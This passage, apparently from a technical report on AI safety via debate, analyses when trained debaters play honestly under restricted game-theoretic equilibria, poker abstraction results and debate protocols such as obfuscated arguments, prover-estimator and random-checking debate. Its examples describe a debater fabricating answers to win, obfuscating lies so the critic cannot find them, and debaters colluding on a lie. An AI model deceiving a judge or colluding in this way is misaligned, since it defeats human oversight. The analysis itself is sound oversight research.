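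The order of commitment now matters too, whereas it makes no difference in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If Alice has to commit first, she picks the bare truth and wins 30% of the time, but if Bob commits first, she wins 60%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid some of this problem in their debate theorem by having Alice commit first, which would also make her truthful in this small example. But if she can commit to a mixture, she again fabricates a third of the time.

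Language models sample words from learned probabilities, so they can randomize between some moves. In a large game, though, the equilibrium may require a mixture of many complex policies, and a network just big enough to express each policy alone may be too small to express the mixture.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, prove that larger networks can partly solve this problem. They start from classical theorems that guarantee an equilibrium when each player's set of options is convex, meaning that any average of two options is also an option, and when averaging has predictable effects on the payoff. These theorems don't cover network weights, because averaging weights can change a network's behavior unpredictably. For example, averaging the weights of a network that always tells the bare truth with those of one that always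 fabricates, number by number, may not produce a network that does each half the time, and could well produce one that outputs nonsense.

Behaviour, however, does average nicely. If Alice tosses a coin to choose which of two networks will play, her expected payoff is the average of their payoffs. Gidel and colleagues therefore treat the players as choosing models, meaning the functions or probability distributions that the weights produce. The payoff is then well behaved, but the set of available models still has gaps, because there may be no single network of the given size that reproduces the coin toss. Their proof fills these gaps in three steps.

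The first step is to allow every mixture of models in the class, which gives the convex hull of the class. The hull has no gaps, so, under technical conditions such as bounded weights, the classical theorem applies and the enlarged game has a value. This value, for players who can freely mix limited networks, can be quite different from the value for unrestricted players. In the debate without supported truth, it is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for unrestricted players.

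The equilibrium mixture might involve infinitely many networks, so the next step is to replace it with a finite number of networks drawn at random from it, each used equally often. Against any particular opponent, this sample performs about as well as the full mixture. It has to do so against every opponent at once, but the payoff changes only gradually with the opponent's weights, so checking a finite grid of opponents is enough. The number of networks needed to come within *ε* of the game's value grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in the opponent's network, divided by *ε*².

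Finally, Gidel and colleagues combine the sampled networks into one larger network. For models that are functions, they set the small networks side by side and scale their last layers so that the outputs add up to the average. For models that are probability distributions, each small network turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a move. The large network divides that interval into equal pieces and assigns each piece to a different small network. Three pieces would be enough for Alice's mixture, with numbers below 2/3 leading to the bare truth and numbers above 2/3 leading to a fabrication. The cuts can't be perfectly sharp, which adds a small error.

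### What the theorem guarantees

The result is that, for networks with *p* parameters, there is a pair *A*₀ and *B*₀ such that

*U*(*A′*, *B*₀) ≤ *U*(*A*₀, *B′*) + *ε*

for all networks *A′* and *B′* with at most *q* parameters, plus a small error from the imperfect cuts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *q* is about *ε*√*p*. In words, neither large network can lose more than *ε* to any *smaller* subnetwork of the other player. A network of equal size might still beat it badly.

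Because of the square root, Alice's network must be much larger than the critics it is safe against. Suppose a developer wants Alice to be safe within 0.1 against any million-parameter critic. The sample needs about 10⁶/0.1², or 10⁸, networks, each with a million parameters, for a total of about 10¹⁴ parameters. A billion-parameter network is safe within 0.1 only against subnetworks with about 3,000 parameters. The omitted factors probably raise the first figure and lower the second. These sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller networks may do as well in a particular game. Alice needs no mixture if her class contains a single policy that secures the value, as it does when she can support the truth.

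The theorem also has several assumptions:

- The payoff must be bilinear in the models, which means that mixing two of one player's models gives the average of their payoffs against any fixed opponent.
- The payoff must change gradually as the weights or the models change.
- The weights must stay within fixed limits.
- Where models are distributions, the networks must use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and must take a single random number as input.

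Gidel and colleagues think the restriction to ReLU units comes from their method of proof. They think extending the result to more than one random input is possible but "very challenging".

One experiment used the Colonel Blotto game, which the proof does not cover. Two colonels with equal armies divide their troops among battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to be unpredictable. An even split, for example, loses to an opponent who concentrates on two fields. The experiment had three battlefields and used a smoothed version of the payoff. Each player was a single ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units, which took 16 random numbers as input and produced a division of troops.

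Gidel and colleagues trained the networks against each other by gradient descent. To test a player, they sampled 5,000 of its troop divisions and searched for the best reply to them, averaging the results over 40 runs. The best reply's advantage shrank during training, and the players learned to avoid both splitting troops evenly and putting them all on one field. Because the reply could be any division of troops, the test came close to measuring exploitability, which is a stricter standard than the theorem guarantees. The results suggest that one small network can be enough and that ordinary training can find it, at least in a game where each player makes a single move.

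### Whether debate meets the assumptions

Because a debate lasts for several turns, the payoff assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose Alice argues for Alaska in two messages. She can talk about glaciers in both or wildlife in both, and either plan wins, but the judge rejects a second message that doesn't follow from the first. If she picks one plan at random before the debate and sticks to it, she always wins. If her network instead averages the two plans message by message, it picks a topic at random for each message, so the topics differ in half of her debates and she loses those. Her payoff is then 0.5, which is lower than the average of the two plans' payoffs, 1.

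Keeping one random number for the whole game restores the assumption. Gidel and colleagues give the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It receives a sampled opening plan and follows it. They count zero-sum games between such players as satisfying their payoff assumption. A language model could instead reread the transcript and work out which plan it had started, but that takes capacity, which the proof does not account for.

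Other features of debate also fit the theorem poorly. The side-by-side construction would average a language model's scores before the model's last step converts them into word probabilities, which is not the same as averaging the probabilities. Players that share weights also can't choose their networks independently. Debates between networks may still have approximate equilibria, but someone writing a safety case couldn't cite the theorem as it stands.

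Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee honesty. It protects Alice only against limited critics, and that protection can hold even when she lies. Alice's policy of fabricating a third of the time is an exact equilibrium for players without supported truth. If Bob lacks Refute, always fabricating is one too.

Gidel and colleagues see some benefit in limiting opponents. The best StarCraft strategy for a player who can perform 10 actions a second differs from the best strategy for one who can perform 100, and a program meant to play people shouldn't have to prepare for attacks no person could make. They make a similar point about generative adversarial networks, where a limited discriminator can make the image generator's task more achievable. An unlimited opponent might win by using unusual inputs that break the other player's vision system.

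This is a fair worry for debate too. An unlimited Bob might beat an honest Alice by finding words that confuse the judge, and her exploitability would then reflect the judge's weakness more than her own. But limiting Bob to arguments that people could find would be dangerous, since he is there to catch the flaws people would miss.

### More capacity, worse play

Restricted equilibria may not improve steadily as networks grow. Waugh and colleagues showed that a similar improvement, which poker researchers had hoped for, does not always occur.

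Full-size poker is too large to solve, so programmers solve a simplified version, called an abstraction, and play its equilibrium in the real game. An abstraction may treat several hands as identical or forbid some bet sizes. It restricts a player in the same way a small network does when it has the same internal state for two different positions, except that the programmer chooses which positions to merge.

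Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks, because they could compute exploitability in it exactly. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. In their abstractions, when the shared card appears, a player learns only whether it matches their private card. They varied how well players could distinguish their private cards, found an equilibrium of each simplified game, and measured how much the first player's strategy could lose in the real game. The figures are in thousandths of a bet per hand.

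| What the player knows about its private card | Exploitability after solving against an equally restricted opponent | Exploitability after solving against an unrestricted opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Whether it is a king | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Jack, queen or king | 359.9 | 55.2 |

When both players learned to tell queens from jacks, the resulting strategy became more exploitable. Allowing more bet sizes could have the same effect. In a version with flexible betting, exploitability was 238.0 when players could bet only all their chips and rose to 373.3 when both could also bet the size of the pot.

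A game can have several equilibria, and the solver may have found a particularly exploitable one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstracted card game. Exploitability was still higher with the finer abstraction (357.7) than with the coarser one (272.2).

This happens because a player with more options can use them to take advantage of the opponent's limitations. The invented debate has the same problem. If Alice can only tell the bare truth and Bob can't refute, her policy has an exploitability of 0.5. If a larger network also lets her fabricate, she will, because fabrication wins more often against this Bob. But fabrication works only on weak critics, so her exploitability rises to 0.8.

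Waugh and colleagues also prove that giving Alice more options can't make her equilibrium strategy more exploitable if her opponent is unrestricted. Her equilibrium strategy is then the one in her class with the best worst case, and a larger class still contains that strategy. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect. A player who prepared against an unrestricted opponent was exploitable for 219.3, even though it knew nothing about its own card until the shared one appeared. A player with full information who prepared against an opponent unable to tell queens from kings was exploitable for 345.7.

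These reversals may be less common in larger games. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to compute exploitability in two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10¹⁸ positions. They tried four methods of abstracting the game, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with every method. The Leduc results therefore show only that reversals can happen, and debate might resemble either game.

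But Johanson and colleagues found another problem, which they compare to overfitting. As their program approached an equilibrium of the simplified game, its exploitability in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose. Tournament results also hid differences in exploitability. In a 2010 competition, two entries lost to the same opponent by 3 and 9 thousandths of a big blind per game, where a big blind is the larger compulsory bet. Their exploitabilities were 135 and 399 in the same units. Folding every hand loses 750. Similarly, debaters that do equally well against one another could perform very differently against a stronger critic.

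### Training against an unrestricted opponent

The proof about unrestricted opponents suggests restricting only one player. Waugh and colleagues considered this infeasible for large games because it would take too much memory, but Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) found a way to do it in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. Their restricted player improves gradually by shifting towards moves that would have done better. In each round, the opponent calculates the most damaging reply to the player's current strategy in one randomly chosen part of the game, then discards that reply before the next round. This reduced the memory needed for the opponent from about 140 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

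They compared this method with ordinary training, in which both players use the same abstraction. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Abstraction | Ordinary training | Unrestricted opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million decision points, simple grouping of hands | 305 | 93 |
| 57 million decision points, finer grouping with some forgetting | 289 | 61 |
| 5.8 billion decision points | 104 | 41 |

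So the ordinary method had missed much better strategies that the same abstraction could represent. One of the smaller players, trained against an unrestricted opponent, was less exploitable than an ordinary player a hundred times its size. Johanson and colleagues also made strategies small enough to fit on a floppy disk. Their exploitabilities were about 218 and 176, lower than those of most of the 2010 competition entries the team had measured.

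In the two smaller abstractions, the new strategies lost head-to-head against the ordinary ones by about 25 and 18 thousandths of a big blind per game, because they traded some profit against limited opponents for safety against stronger ones. A developer who chose between debaters by having them debate each other could easily pick the more exploitable one.

For debate, this suggests training a small Alice against the strongest critic available, perhaps one with far more parameters or much longer written reasoning. In the invented game, Alice fabricates every time against a Bob without Refute, but only one time in three against an unrestricted Bob. A stronger critic can't reduce that rate to zero, because the mixture is already the least exploitable policy in her class.

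Poker is also easier to work with than debate in two respects. First, Johanson and colleagues could calculate the best reply exactly within each sampled part of the game, whereas a debate has too many possible arguments, of too many kinds, to search. Second, the rules of poker determine who wins a hand without error, whereas a debate's judge is fallible. For a very strong critic, misleading such a judge may be easier than finding mistakes, as it was for the long-winded critic described by Kenton and colleagues.

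### Limits that help

A restriction that rules out convincing lies can help the judge even though it hurts the player. If Alice's network can neither support the truth nor fabricate, she always states the truth without support. She wins only 30% of debates, but all her answers are right.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more surprising case. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. If they play exactly 100 rounds, this is also true of the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both players therefore expect defection in round 100, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Unrestricted players defect throughout and get 100 each, when they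 could have had 300 each by always cooperating.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that limits on the complexity of strategies can make cooperation possible, even if those limits are very loose. The usual model of a limited player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state after each round. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, considers machines with at least two states but fewer states than rounds. One such machine plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

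Against tit-for-tat, the only profitable deviation with these payoffs is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 301. A machine with fewer than 100 states can't do this. As long as both sides cooperate, it must revisit some state by round 100, and from then on it repeats its earlier cooperation. If it defects earlier, it gains 1 in that round but loses at least 2 in the next. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore in a restricted equilibrium with 300 each, because neither player can represent the profitable deviation.

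Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality (extended abstract)*, likewise modelled bounded rationality as a limit on computing resources. The players' limits can differ. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a very simple neural network. Each can play some strategies that the other can't, but cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium outcome if both are limited enough.

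Cooperation of this kind isn't always good for oversight, because players with a shared bonus could cooperate on a lie. Restrictions can also create bad equilibria along with good ones. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that as games get longer, under certain conditions on the machines' sizes, the equilibrium payoffs come to fill the whole range of possible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. That range includes the payoffs from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection. This would be a problem for a protocol that needs *every* equilibrium to be honest.

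### Charging for computation

A game can penalize complex strategies instead of forbidding them. Gidel and colleagues cite Halpern and Pass (2015) for games that penalize players for the time complexity of their strategies. A developer who deducted reward for long written reasoning would be doing something similar.

Such a penalty can remove an honest equilibrium even when the network can express the honest strategy. If Alice loses 0.25 in the full debate game whenever she works out a supporting argument, supported truth earns her 0.55 against the generic attack, less than the 0.6 for fabrication. Bob responds by refuting occasionally, and in equilibrium Alice fabricates one time in seven and Bob refutes one time in fourteen. If Bob can't refute at all, Alice always fabricates.

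Payoff penalties can also leave a game with no equilibrium. For example, this happens in the debate without supported truth if each player incurs a tiny penalty for randomising. In the original equilibrium, each player did equally well with either of two moves, so each can now avoid the penalty by always making the same one. But if both players do that, they return to the cycle from bare truth to generic attack to fabrication to refutation. Randomising takes a language model almost no computation, so this particular penalty is unrealistic.

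A penalty for keeping unused abilities is easier to imagine. In an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever once the other defects. If both cooperate, neither carries out the threat, so a player penalized for every internal state does better by dropping the states needed to punish. The other can then defect freely. Bob's ability to refute Alice also goes unused while she is honest. If keeping it lowers his payoff at all, he does better without it, and Alice then stays honest only as long as true answers with support are available to her and easy enough to produce.

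Abreu and Rubinstein showed that in endlessly repeated games, if players care about payoff first and use the size of their machine only to break ties, they can't reach some of the equilibrium payoffs available to unrestricted players. But Hernández and Solan (2014) prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that all of those payoffs become possible again if memory has a real cost and players may choose their machines at random.

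## How much computation honest play needs in debate protocols

In the small games above, a player's policy class either contained an honest move or didn't. In a real debate, whether a network can play honestly depends partly on how much computation the protocol requires for honest play, and on how that compares with the computation needed to lie. If a policy class contains a dishonest strategy but not the honest reply to it, the liar can win even with perfect training and a perfect judge. Debate protocols differ considerably in whether a class large enough to contain the dishonest strategy is also large enough to contain the honest reply.

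### Debaters without limits

Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem covers some computations that take exponential time. A standard way to debate such a computation shows how much the players must compute. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a program that runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Alice states what the program's memory contains at the halfway point. Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds, only one step is left, which the judge checks.

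Alice can lie just by inventing a plausible memory state, but to know which half is wrong, Bob has to run the program for 2<sup>99</sup> steps, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The theorem gives both players unlimited computing power, so Bob can always reply, but no physical network could compute his reply. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed part of an argument can be far harder than writing the argument.

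### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI researchers ran with human debaters in 2019. The debates were about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters often made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore introduced cross-examination, in which a player questions copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. A liar then has to settle the details early or risk contradicting herself.

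Cross-examination didn't help when an argument was too big for either player to understand. If the honest player couldn't point to a flaw, the rules treated the argument as correct. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Quick tests show that it is composite without revealing its factors. Alice, the dishonest player, claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

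Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell which part of a range contains the smaller factor, he could find it with about a thousand such answers. But no known method can factor a number like this in a feasible time. Alice needs almost no computation to lie. Making both players larger wouldn't fix this, because Alice could choose a longer number.

Bob could truthfully say that the argument contains an error he can't find. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. A judge who accepts this objection will reject many honest arguments, and one who ignores it will accept the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. Random checks don't help much unless the argument is short or contains many errors. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 random steps has a 1% chance of finding the error.

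Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many false claims to build on. She doesn't need to know which ones are false, so a policy could do this with little more than the ability to generate plausible subclaims.

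They conclude that if debaters can compute only for polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in MA, the class of problems with proofs of manageable length that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check. They suspect that experts are justified in believing many things without being able to write such a proof.

### Writing out every step

One response is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a protocol in which Alice lists every step of her computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Some steps depend on human judgment, which the theory treats as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step.

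Suppose computing the answer takes *T* steps, including oracle queries. An honest Alice performs these steps and writes them down, and an honest Bob performs them too and looks for a difference between his results and hers. Each needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, where the logarithm comes from tracking positions in the computation.

Even if Alice has unlimited computing power and spends exponential time designing a subtle lie, a false transcript must contain a wrong step, and Bob can find it by doing the *T* steps himself. So a policy class that can carry out those steps reliably contains the honest reply to every lie about them, including lies too complex for the class to produce.

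But *T* may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that has learned efficient shortcuts from a huge amount of training data. Suppose it reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps, which is too long for a policy that can write only 100,000 words of reasoning. The question can't be debated, but the protocol fails safely, since Alice can't write a false argument of that length either.

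Alice could instead write out her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob challenges, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if one of her steps is false and neither player knows which, Bob doesn't know which one to challenge, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns. One proposed remedy is to let Bob test Alice on similar problems in which he has secretly planted solutions, but this works only for some kinds of problem.

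Doubly-efficient debate also requires a very accurate model of human judgment. If Alice predicts the judge's answers correctly 99% of the time, an honest transcript with 10,000 such predictions will contain about 100 errors, and Bob can win by pointing to any of them.

For questions on which people disagree, Alice gives a probability instead. In one example, she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she expects three quarters of human raters to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the result with her estimate. The precision she needs depends on a number *K*, which limits how much the final answer can shift when the oracle's probabilities change slightly. The honest players' time grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the proof require Alice's estimate to match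 the poll to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge needs about 20 million ratings to check it. A practical version would surely use looser constants, but a network that can predict opinion only to within five points can't play the strategy the proof describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming the AI systems are too powerful here, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle could be enough.

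### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, brings back recursion without requiring Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into *q* subclaims. Bob assigns probabilities to these, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
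3. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the original claim. If this differs from his earlier estimate, and Alice predicted the direction of the difference, she earns a reward.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the process repeats until they reach a claim the judge can decide.

Bob can now answer the argument about RSA-2048 with little computation. If Alice has chosen X so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side, he can give each of her two claims a 50% chance and add that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his belief that the number is composite. To exploit his uncertainty, Alice would have to know whether 50% is too high or too low for one of the claims, which requires knowing something about the factor's location.

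But a dishonest Bob can use vague probabilities against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true. Bob says exactly one is false, which implies that her conclusion is false, and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Each of his estimates is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them.

To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*. In the example with 100 subclaims, *ρ* is 100. The available reward also grows by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so that an honest Alice recovers what she lost earlier when Bob's estimates are finally checked against the judge's verdict. Unstable arguments fail whether they are true or false,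 which makes the protocol safer but less useful. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability because an error in the earlier one had undermined their main theorem. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability, not its probability given the other subclaims.

### The size of the estimator

For every policy Alice might use, the theorem guarantees that some Bob can limit her reward, with a circuit of size on the order of

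*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/*η*<sup>2</sup>.

The question is *n* bits long, the debate has depth *d*, and *η* is the extra payoff Alice can get beyond what she earns for accuracy. Bob's circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, each of which may consult Alice's policy. The class that contains a lie therefore may not contain the honest reply, but a class larger by a polynomial factor does, provided *q* stays small and fixed.

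That factor can be huge. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, all of them true, so that *ρ* is 1.5, and the debate has three levels. The formula then gives about 3.5 billion operations per bit of the question to guarantee that Alice answers 95% of questions correctly, even though the whole argument has only 27 claims at the bottom. The formula is an upper limit, so a much smaller Bob might be enough, but it guarantees less computation than checking everything only when the argument is very large. Bob also has to state a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and with 99 subclaims the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about 10<sup>89</sup>.

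Even a modest polynomial allowance may exceed the network's capacity when one network plays both roles. Suppose Alice and Bob share weights and have the same limit on written reasoning, and Alice's lie uses all of the network's capacity. Bob has to consult her policy many times to reply, which takes more computation than the network can do. A larger network might not help, because Alice could use the extra capacity to tell a more complex lie, and Bob would then need a still larger network. Buhl and colleagues face the same difficulty with the efficient pair of models in their safety case, because they also measure Bob's efficiency relative to Alice's.

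A developer could break this cycle by restricting Alice more than Bob. Both might use the same weights, but Alice would get 1,000 words of reasoning and Bob 100,000. Bob could use his to work out how Alice would respond to many variations of her argument. This works only if the network can make good use of the extra words.

Sharing weights also makes it harder to train the players as the theorem requires. The theorem's guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a policy first, because the proof constructs Bob from her policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response. If Alice and Bob share weights, every update to Bob also changes Alice.

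The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps the final circuit from being too large. But each correction requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute, so the construction "cannot be run", as the paper acknowledges. Ordinary training would have to find a suitable Bob from rewards alone.

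### Checking at random

Bob needs much less computation in the protocol by Li and colleagues, where he makes random checks like the earlier ones on published papers. The players agree beforehand on how subclaims combine, for example by majority vote, and Alice's answers to the subclaims must imply the claim she is defending. Bob either makes a sensitivity challenge, which he wins if her argument is too fragile, or picks a subclaim at random for her to defend in the same way.

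The measure used for the challenge is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a nonnegative weight *t*<sub>i</sub> so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible total weight. Using weights with this total, Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>i</sub>/*ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. This *ρ* measures the same thing as the stability of a prover-estimator debate.

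Suppose Alice needs a majority of 99 papers, which is 50, and says that 66 support her. Her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of those papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The earlier one-in-four chance, which came from exact fractions of the literature, corresponds to a sensitivity of 4. In the fragile argument that rests on exactly 50 papers, each paper needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50 and Bob's challenge succeeds against a limit of 4.

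Now suppose each paper's soundness depends in the same way on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. There are 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. But Bob follows a lie through all three levels in at least one of every 64 runs on average, so the number of runs needed to catch it scales with 64 instead of 970,299. 191 independent runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

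| Method | Claims that Alice must answer | Claims that the judge must check | Bob's chance of catching a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 970,299 at the bottom level | 1 | Certain, if he can check every claim himself |
| Li and colleagues, one run | 297 | 1 | At least 1 in 64 |
| Li and colleagues, 191 runs | 56,727 | 191 | At least 95% |

In this protocol, almost any policy class that contains a lie also contains the honest reply, because Bob's random picks take almost no capacity when the rule is a majority vote. More complicated rules could be harder for him because the weights have to satisfy a condition for each sensitive block, and an arbitrary rule for combining 99 subclaims could have more blocks than any computer could list. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple, which seems reasonable if people have to agree on the rule in advance.

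The limits on sensitivity and depth also rule out the argument about RSA-2048. If Alice divides the possible factors into a huge number of small ranges, all of her claims have to be true, so the argument is far too sensitive. If she divides them into four ranges at a time, the argument passes the challenge, but after three levels she has only 64 ranges, each too large for the judge to check.

### Moving work from the policy to the protocol

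In most debate protocols, catching a lie depends on Bob's skill at finding it. Li and colleagues instead repeat the debate to make up for what Bob doesn't know, so the developer needs more runs rather than a more capable critic. This is practical at depth three, but the number of runs grows as 4<sup>depth</sup>, which is about a million at depth ten.

Repetition also increases the honesty margin. In a single run, a false answer may reduce Alice's chance of winning by only 1/64. The earlier bound divides the payoff shortfall by the margin, so a shortfall of 0.016 would allow dishonesty on every question. If Alice has to win all 191 runs, the margin is 0.95, and the same shortfall would allow dishonesty on less than 2% of questions.

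But the shortfall may grow too, because an honest Alice who makes mistakes is more likely to lose at least once over repeated runs. Suppose her main answer is right but she gets 1% of the bottom-level claims wrong, and Bob is equally likely to reach any bottom-level claim. She wins a single run 99% of the time, but wins all 191 only 15% of the time. The developer could allow a few losses, but a liar might lose only 1.6% of runs, and it would take thousands of runs to distinguish her reliably from an honest player who loses 1%. The published guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. Even a large network may be unable to represent that strategy, although Bob's honest strategy now fits in a tiny one.

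When Alice does have that ability, the guarantee is stronger than a Stackelberg equilibrium because honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. If her claim is true and she has a suitable argument, Alice wins every run against any Bob. If it is false, Bob is almost certain to win after enough runs by checking at random, whichever lie she tells. In a single run, he could do better if he happened to know which paper she had misdescribed and chose it. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable because Bob can learn one sampling rule and keep using it as Alice changes, whereas the estimator's best probabilities depend on how she currently plays.

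### What a black box costs

To show that no black-box protocol can do fundamentally better than theirs, Li and colleagues consider two possible judges who agree about most of the bottom-level claims but whose answers lead to opposite conclusions. For any method of checking, it is possible to place their disagreements where that method rarely looks. Someone who asks *m* questions then has at most an *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> chance of noticing any difference. To be right with probability 1 − *ε* whichever judge is the real one, they need

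*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

For 95% reliability in a debate with sensitivity 4 and depth 3, this means at least 58 questions, while 191 are enough for their protocol. The limit applies to Bob and the judge together, so Bob can't avoid it by consulting human judgment privately. The theorem also assumes that he knows nothing about that judgment except the answers he gets. It doesn't account for the possibility that a real network might have learned from its training data which kinds of paper tend to be unsound, and could check those first. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

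Extra assumptions about the black box can make Bob unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they design proofs in which Alice alone convinces the judge. This doesn't work for every computation that uses a black box, because the judge has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right. But if the result survives errors in a small share *ε* of the answers, some of their protocols need only about 1/*ε* checks. One check is enough if the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Human judgment probably can't be put into that form, although a database can.

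Without a critic, the network doesn't need to produce an honest reply, but Alice must still be able to construct the proof. The protocols of Chen and colleagues also require someone to specify the whole computation as a circuit in advance, whereas a debater can invent subclaims as the argument develops.

These theories generally take the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement between raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. If most people share a misconception, an honest player who predicts their verdict perfectly will repeat the misconception.

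The proofs also limit running time or circuit size, not the number of weights or layers. An algorithm can run for longer on a longer question, but a trained network can do more computation only by writing more. Some of the information a network needs can't be computed from the question. The proofs let a player look up any human judgment in one step, whereas a network has to have learned it. If Bob's weights don't contain the fact that an expedited passport takes two weeks, he could reason about the vacation for even an exponential number of steps and still have no reply to Alice.

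## What a network of fixed size can represent, and whether honesty takes more of it

Applying the proofs about debate to a trained network means converting running time into quantities a developer sets in advance: the number of weights, the number of layers and the length of the written reasoning.

According to universal approximation theorems, a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, provided it has enough units. It may need exponentially many. A developer usually starts with a network of fixed size, and the theorems don't guarantee that this network is big enough to approximate a given function within the permitted error.

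A network with a trillion 16-bit weights cannot represent most rules for answering yes-or-no questions, even if every question is shorter than six characters of plain text. The weights have 2<sup>1.6 × 10¹³</sup> possible settings, but there are 2<sup>2⁴⁴</sup> ways to assign yes or no to all 44-bit questions, and 2⁴⁴ is about 1.76 × 10¹³. Nearly all of the rules that don't fit are patternless, and nobody would want a network to learn them, so the limit matters here only if it excludes the honest strategy.

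### Weights, layers and written steps

The limit on how many policies a network can represent depends only on its weights. Arranging the same number of weights in more layers doesn't raise it, and neither does longer reasoning, because each setting of the weights still gives only one policy. This limit matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as passport processing times.

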